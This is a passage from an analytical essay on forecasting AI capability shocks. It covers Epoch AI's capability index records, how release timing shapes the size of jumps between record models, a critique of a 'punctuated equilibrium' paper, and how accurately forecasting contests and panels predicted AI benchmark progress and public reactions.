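There is no good reason to expect shocks to be evenly spaced. Epoch AI calls the scale of the index arbitrary, and a step of 15 points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of anything people care about. Shocks seem more likely to come in clusters, because a single skill, such as keeping track of a long task, may be the last one that several uses require.

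A general index can also obscure a threshold specific to one subject. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable 5.1 led Epoch AI's separate software engineering index by 167 to 164. If an important programming threshold lay at 166 on the software index, Fable 5.1 had crossed it and GPT-6 Astra had not, even though Astra scored higher on the general index.

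The density of one threshold per 15 points is invented, but someone could try to estimate it by counting past crossings. The record rose by about 35 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Suppose a historian identifies two important crossings in that stretch, such as useful reasoning in 2024 and dangerous cyber skills in 2026. At 14 points a year, this implies a 55% chance of at least one crossing in a given year. But a count of two has a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 7, so the yearly chance could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

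This model at least shows how a change in compute would affect the forecast. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, and each doubling of the product of compute and efficiency adds the same number of points to the record. The table gives the yearly chance of crossing a randomly placed threshold under two assumptions about efficiency.

| | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 60-fold a year |
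|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 5-fold | 61% | 61% |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 56% | 58% |
| Compute stops growing | 32% | 49% |

The top row is the same in both columns because both have to match the observed 14 points a year. The slowdown that Epoch AI thinks could begin around 2027 barely changes the result. A complete halt in compute growth would halve the chance if efficiency improves slowly, but reduce it by only a fifth if efficiency improves quickly. So the disagreement about how fast algorithms improve matters more here than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's compute trend. The unknown number of thresholds matters more than either.

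### The steps between record models

The actual records are less regular than either model assumes. The dates and scores below come from Epoch AI's 2026 data insight on GPT-4's long lead, and I calculated the steps by subtraction. The series starts with GPT-4, which scored 125.82 in March 2023.

| Date | New record | ECI | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.86 | +1.0 |
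| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.57 | +0.7 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.78 | +1.2 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.00 | +1.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | 135.85 | +5.9 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.56 | +0.7 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.74 | +6.2 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.92 | +2.2 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.10 | +2.2 |
| 10 June and 7 August 2025 | o3-pro, then GPT-5 | 150.00 | +2.9 over both |
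| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.48 | +0.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | +3.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | +1.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.85 | +1.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | +2.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | +3.4 |

More than a third of the total rise came on two dates in late 2024. All the other steps are smaller than the margin of error on a typical score, so their exact order means little.

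How surprising the September step was depends on the trend used for comparison. By 12 September, the record had risen 6.6 points in twelve weeks. By AI Impacts' method, that put it about three months ahead of the reasoning era's trend of 14 points a year, and about ten months ahead of the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for models without reasoning. The slower trend is closer to what someone could have known the day before, so the first reasoning models were probably the largest capability shock on the index, although they look unremarkable on a trend line that starts with them.

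DeepSeek R1, which isn't in the table, scored 139.71 in January 2025, three points below the record o1 had set a month earlier. Yet R1 was followed by the largest one-day loss of market value in history, and nothing similar happened after o1-preview or o1. A forecaster who knew every ECI score in advance and ranked the releases by the size of their gains would still have predicted the panic for the wrong months.

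Most people also notice a new model's improvement over the last one they tried, as they did with ChatGPT, rather than its improvement over the previous record. GPT-5 was less than three points better than o3, which paying users had been able to try since April, and many of them found GPT-5 disappointing. But it was 24 points better than GPT-4. When Epoch AI compared each generation with the one before on the tests people followed at the time, it found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

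The delay before other developers catch up is a more promising predictor of shocks like R1. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. R1 beat o1-mini's score 130 days after o1-mini's release, near the short end of that range. Someone who knew about these delays in September 2024 could have expected a good Chinese reasoning model in the first half of 2025, but could not have predicted from them how investors would react.

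The same method gives dates for more recent capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag in cyber skills is longer, at six to seven months. When a company withholds a model because of its hacking ability, defenders can therefore expect a downloadable model of similar skill about half a year later. Such a release is one of the few events in AI that outsiders can date in advance, and it could alarm the public again even though specialists have already seen the capability.

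A Sputnik moment in Huw Roberts's strict sense, in which a Chinese model surpasses the American ones, would require a much bigger step. In June 2026 Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 scored 152.72, almost nine points below GPT-5.5 Pro. To overtake GPT-5.5 Pro in one release, a Chinese company would have had to gain more than any company had gained on any date in the table.

### Release timing

Companies decide when the public sees a new capability, which affects both the number and the size of the shocks. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. If it had released only the full o1, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken the record in October with a score of 134.34, and o1 would have beaten it by 8.4 points. The largest step in the series would then have been a third larger, with the same underlying technology.

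Delaying a release can remove a step. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December, three days after releasing o1 through its API, but didn't release a version of o3 until April. By then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the lead, so o3 raised the record by only 2.2 points. It might have raised it by more than four in December.

People inside a company, and any partners it chooses, may therefore be surprised months before everyone else. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners were at work with Mythos Preview before the model's public release. This gave defenders time to prepare, which may have prevented a worse shock later. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But few criminals may have wanted to use the public version anyway, and a poll would miss attacks that victims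 didn't notice.

A model kept secret is harder to plan for, because whether its release causes a shock depends on what other laboratories do in the meantime. Suppose a company is six months ahead and withholds its model for six months. If its rivals catch up in that time, the public sees nothing unusual; otherwise, it sees all of the accumulated progress at once.

Competition should normally make steps smaller. With progress of 14 points a year, seven records a year average two points each, whereas two records would average seven. In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, so Astra beat the existing record by about two points. If Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 a week later, the margin would have been about four.

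But the history since GPT-4 fits this account only partly. GPT-4 kept the lead for 352 days, far longer than any later model, but the model that overtook it did so by only one point, perhaps because Anthropic was still catching up and OpenAI was working on other things. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set these records, and OpenAI did so on 12 of the 16 dates, so one company's release schedule can noticeably change how often the frontier appears to jump.

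More competitors can also increase the number of *expectation* shocks. ChatGPT and R1 both came from companies that gave away something their rivals had kept restricted or expensive. With ten capable laboratories instead of three, at least one is more likely to do this early, even as each new record becomes less impressive.

### Does punctuated equilibrium predict a rate?

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* seems to offer a theory of how often shocks occur. It borrows an idea from evolutionary biology, that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. It argues that AI likewise develops through calm periods that end in abrupt "phase transitions", which have become more frequent.

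The paper proposes a formal test for such a transition. Let *pᵢ* be the share of all AI use that belongs to one type of system in one setting. The entropy of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

*H* is low when one system dominates and high when use is spread evenly over many. A phase transition occurs when *H* rises faster than a critical rate, λ. The paper states that this happened with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and suggests watching the rate of change for early warning.

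But the paper gives no value for λ and no measurements of *H* for either event, and leaves the calibration to future work. Without λ, one can't check whether the test would have detected ChatGPT and DeepSeek, or how many false alarms it would have raised in between. So far, the test only describes events that people already consider important.

The formula may also miss the kind of event it was designed to detect. Suppose five systems each have 20% of all use, so that *H* is 1.61. A much better system then appears and takes 90%, leaving four others with 2.5% each. *H* falls to 0.46, so this upheaval fails the test, which counts only increases in *H*. ChatGPT came to dominate chatbot use within weeks, so it could also fail the paper's test, depending on how the types of system are defined. DeepSeek fits better because it took customers from the leaders. Measuring the size of the change in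 *H*, regardless of direction, would solve this problem.

The claim that transitions are speeding up rests on few examples. The paper dates the start of the present era to the transformer in 2017, and later breaks to June 2020, November 2022 and September 2024. The gaps are about 36, 29 and 22 months. If that pattern had continued, another break would have come about 15 months later, around the end of 2025, but the paper concludes that the developments of early 2026 were not a phase transition. People also tend to divide the recent past more finely than the distant past, which would make the gaps appear to shrink even if transitions were not speeding up.

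It does make two more specific claims. One is that the next transition will come from a better-organised system of specialised models rather than a larger single model. This predicts the kind of event but not how often such events will happen. The other is that developers now release models in a wave around the Lunar New Year because each expects the others to do so. In early 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu AI all released models within a few weeks, as did three American companies. If this pattern continues, we can expect more AI headlines in February. But the evidence covers little more than one season, and the record on Epoch AI's index rose by only about one point in that wave.

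The entropy test could still become useful if someone tried it on real data. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter already publish each model's share of their traffic, so a researcher could set λ using data up to a given date and then count how many of the test's later alarms came before a real upheaval.

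## How well forecasters have anticipated AI surprises

Since 2021, several contests and panels have recorded predictions about AI. Most of their forecasters expected language models to improve more slowly than they did, though some well-known predictions have overestimated progress. Very few of the predictions concern how people would react.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants gave probability distributions for the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years, and each benchmark carried a $5,000 prize pool. One of them was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's own group had compiled and on which the best program scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, which contains multiple-choice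 exam questions from many subjects. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

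The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected MATH scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result came almost three years early. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

The surprise on MATH came entirely from one model, Google's Minerva, and Google published its score on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their forecast for the following June would still have been far too low, because they expected 21% and the record reached 69.6%.

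Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution an entrant could submit. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result, but he was fairly sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. The MATH result, 50.3%, was at roughly the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

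Researchers had tested only a few models on MATH by 2021, so forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested using the early history of other benchmarks instead. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting missing words, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. Such early gains are a sensible base rate, although the reader proposed using them only after seeing the MATH result.

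The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger contest from June to October 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

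| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' underestimation of all four outcomes is better counted as one large mistake than as four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four together. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this assumes that the outcomes were independent, so it exaggerates how badly they did. The experts seem to have made a smaller mistake, since they gave the outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

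The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their mistake about AI therefore didn't come from general pessimism about technology.

Forecasters did better after Minerva. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares predictions from the summer of 2022 with the best results as of 30 June 2023. Steinhardt made his own forecasts this time, and the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could have read his published predictions, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

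Two results per forecaster are too few to tell skill from luck, but the timing suggests that accuracy depended heavily on noticing the latest news. In the first round of the Institute's tournament, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They had not accounted for Minerva, which appeared close to the deadline, and the record passed 55% a year before the date they were forecasting.

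### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In an AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores below. The last column converts each error into months by dividing it by the benchmark's actual rise over the year.

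| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1 too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9 too fast |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 5 too slow |
| OSWorld (using ordinary computer programs) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 3 too slow |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Less than 1 too slow |

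These forecasts were much better than those for 2022. Epoch AI considers only the Cybench forecast a clear failure, because it missed by 20 points. Measured in time, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was further off, since the record rose only nine points all year. Faulty problems in the benchmark may partly explain that error. Epoch AI doubts that they held scores down, but OpenAI's February 2026 audit implies that no model could fairly have scored much above 84%.

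The Cybench forecasters failed partly because some didn't extend the existing trend. Others wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention.

The best record for 2026 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month. One question concerned the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's December 2025 model, GPT-5.2, scored 33%.

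The experts' forecast of 14% is already wrong under the question's rules, because the Institute will count GPT-5.2's score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The experts appear to have been five years too slow, but the actual error may be smaller. LiveCodeBench Pro regularly replaces its problems, and GPT-5.2 earned its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025. Later sets may be harder.

The panel also predicted METR's time horizon under the strict version, which requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours in May. If the horizon then doubled every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. Even at the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would reach nearly seven hours.

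The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* dates the survey to between 20 April and 11 May. METR published its new measurement on 8 May, so panellists who answered earlier didn't have it. The median forecast for December turned out to be only 18 minutes above what a model had already achieved, which amounted to predicting almost no progress for the rest of the year.

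People who follow AI closely can also underestimate its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a blogger's review of predictions from mid-January, says that the forecast for METR's 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too low by early March. The blogger also concluded at first that AI had disproved the prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but later found this less clear.

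### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could become able to automate its own research within about two years. The group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. It has since revised that figure to about 75%.

The scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025. By the end of that year, the OSWorld record had passed 65%, but the SWE-bench Verified record had not passed 85%.

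Slower progress would delay the scenario's main dates modestly. In *AI 2027*, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months and happen in March 2028, while at 75% it would happen in November 2027. These estimates assume a constant pace, but the scenario relies on AI research speeding itself up, so an early delay could lead to much longer delays later.

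A group that grades its own predictions also has some freedom in choosing what to count. The scenario was set near the fast end of what its contributors believed, not at their average expectation. Lifland, who helped write it, had a median date for general AI of around 2031. Such a scenario should usually turn out too fast, so progress at 65% to 75% of its pace is not a bad result. Progress that same year was faster than most superforecasters had expected in 2022.

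Metaculus's median date for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND. But between 2025 and 2026, the median for a lesser target, "weakly general AI", moved to a later date.

A median can move later even if nobody becomes more pessimistic. Suppose forecasters think there is a steady chance *p* each year that the event will happen. The median wait is then

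$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)} \text{ years}$$

If an event has a constant 30% chance of happening each year, the median wait for it is about two years. The wait stays at about two years for as long as the event doesn't happen, so the median date moves a year later with each year that passes.

The question's wording also affects the forecasts. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a long conversation test and two written tests, and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from limited play. Companies have little commercial reason to put one system through all four. The later median may partly reflect doubt that anyone will do so, rather than a judgment about how capable AI has become.

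### Levels, dates and reactions

Forecasters need different kinds of knowledge to predict what level AI will reach on a measure, when a particular event will happen, and how people will react to it.

Forecasters have been reasonably good at predicting scores a year ahead when a benchmark had some history and scores were already well above zero, as in most of the 2025 survey. Their forecasts failed for MATH in 2022 and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026. Models had done badly on both benchmarks until then, and scores on such benchmarks can rise suddenly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

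Predicting a date requires knowing when somebody will try and when they will announce the result. For example, after the MATH surprise of 2022, a mathematician reading Steinhardt's post noticed that Metaculus's expected date for an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had hardly moved, although the two tasks are clearly related. Minerva was published on the last day of the forecasting period, which shows that the date of a result can be arbitrary even when the level of performance is not.

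There is little evidence on how well forecasters anticipate reactions. The most relevant questions in the 2025 survey covered spending, public worry and OpenAI's own assessment of its risks. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. Even with the right one, the threefold growth that the more optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

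The forecasters overestimated public worry about AI, though they seem to have underestimated how much people would pay for it. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

The risk questions can be graded with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

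Here *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in several areas, and it did so in three:

| Area | Median forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | 0.49 |
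| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | 0.12 |

The forecasters' average Brier score on the three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that they had no skill. Most of the error came from the weapons question, where they doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert training.

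None of these scored contests included a forecast of a market fall or of a government's response to a particular AI release. Such forecasts may still exist, since investors rarely publish their expectations and a thorough search of forecasting sites might find some. The nearest published example is probably *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, an essay software developer Jeffrey Emanuel posted on 25 January 2025, two days before Nvidia's record loss. Emanuel listed DeepSeek's efficiency among several reasons to think the shares were overpriced, but he gave no date or probability for a fall. The essay also spread so widely that weekend that it may have contributed to the selling.

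American officials did rather better with Sputnik. In their 1955 satellite plan, they predicted most of the political reaction, though they didn't give probabilities either.

Some researchers have begun to ask forecasters directly about the consequences of AI progress. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants forecast how fast AI would progress, and what would happen to society, if certain hypothetical conditions came true. Such questions could separate forecasters' views of the technology from their views of the public. But researchers can score an answer only if its condition comes true, and the sample of eighteen was small.

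### Which methods can give a warning?

The RAND review compares the main ways of forecasting general AI. Language models drafted most of its text and RAND's researchers checked it, so it is best read as a summary of other people's work. It focuses on when general AI will arrive, but its criticisms also apply to shorter-term forecasts.

Trend extrapolation has the best record on ordinary questions. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than a rule that extended the current trend, and even worse than one that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

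This result is limited evidence about AI forecasting because the 38 questions scored so far also cover weapons, energy and climate technology. The Institute says the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. On MATH in 2021, predicting no change would have given 6.9%, which was even further off than the contestants' forecast.

RAND's main objection to extrapolation is that it "cannot predict discontinuities". This is true by definition, but it matters less for AI than one might expect because the broad measures have stayed close to their trends. Extrapolation more often fails because forecasters have too little data to fit a line, or because companies train their models for the test and the score stops measuring what people care about. As a warning tool, it is most useful for estimating roughly when AI will cross a known threshold. The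 British AI Security Institute's figures on cyber tasks gave such an estimate before Mythos Preview.

**Expert judgment** can draw on facts that don't yet appear in trend data. In the 2022 tournament, experts predicted the four AI outcomes more accurately than superforecasters did, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions. Steinhardt thinks the setting matters. Experts who made formal predictions with some money at stake did much better than those he had talked to informally the year before, although people who volunteer predictions may also know more.

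A panel's median can hide large disagreements. RAND cites the Institute's expert panel, which was asked whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. An official who hears only the median doesn't learn either group's reasons.

In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks, so short-term records do little to settle such disagreements. Surveys are also slow. The large AI Impacts surveys, whose forecast dates moved so much after 2022, come out a year or more apart, whereas four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, according to RAND.

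**Prediction markets and forecasting sites** react much faster, and RAND credits Metaculus with good calibration on clear, short-term questions. (A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Markets and forecasting sites do less well on distant events. A contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth 61 cents today at 5% interest, even if the event is certain, so traders have little reason to correct a price that is too low. RAND adds that where few people trade, a rich participant with a stake in the answer can move the price.

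The biggest weakness in forecasting AI surprises may be that the people who know most don't take part. One entrant in the 2022 forecasting contests wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Some readers thought he should have used what he knew to make the forecast more accurate. Others replied that he owed confidentiality to the company that had told him. They were right about his duty, but when insiders stay out, a market can miss a finished model that dozens of people have already tested.

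**Scenario exercises** mostly don't try to predict. RAND recommends treating forecasts of advanced AI the way defence planners treat contingencies such as a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for if the event is plausible and serious enough, whatever its exact probability. In exercises held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied a great deal with how they defined general AI and how much time they thought they had, so a planner should work through several versions of a scenario.

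Of these methods, only scenarios routinely describe reactions. *AI 2027* includes a stock-market boom and a large protest in Washington. Scenarios can help officials notice that they have no plan for a market panic, even if nobody can say when one will occur. They can also be too vague to be wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. This fairly summarizes expert opinion, but no outcome could contradict it. *AI 2027* was easier to check because it gave numbers and dates, and its creators were able to discover that its timeline was too fast.
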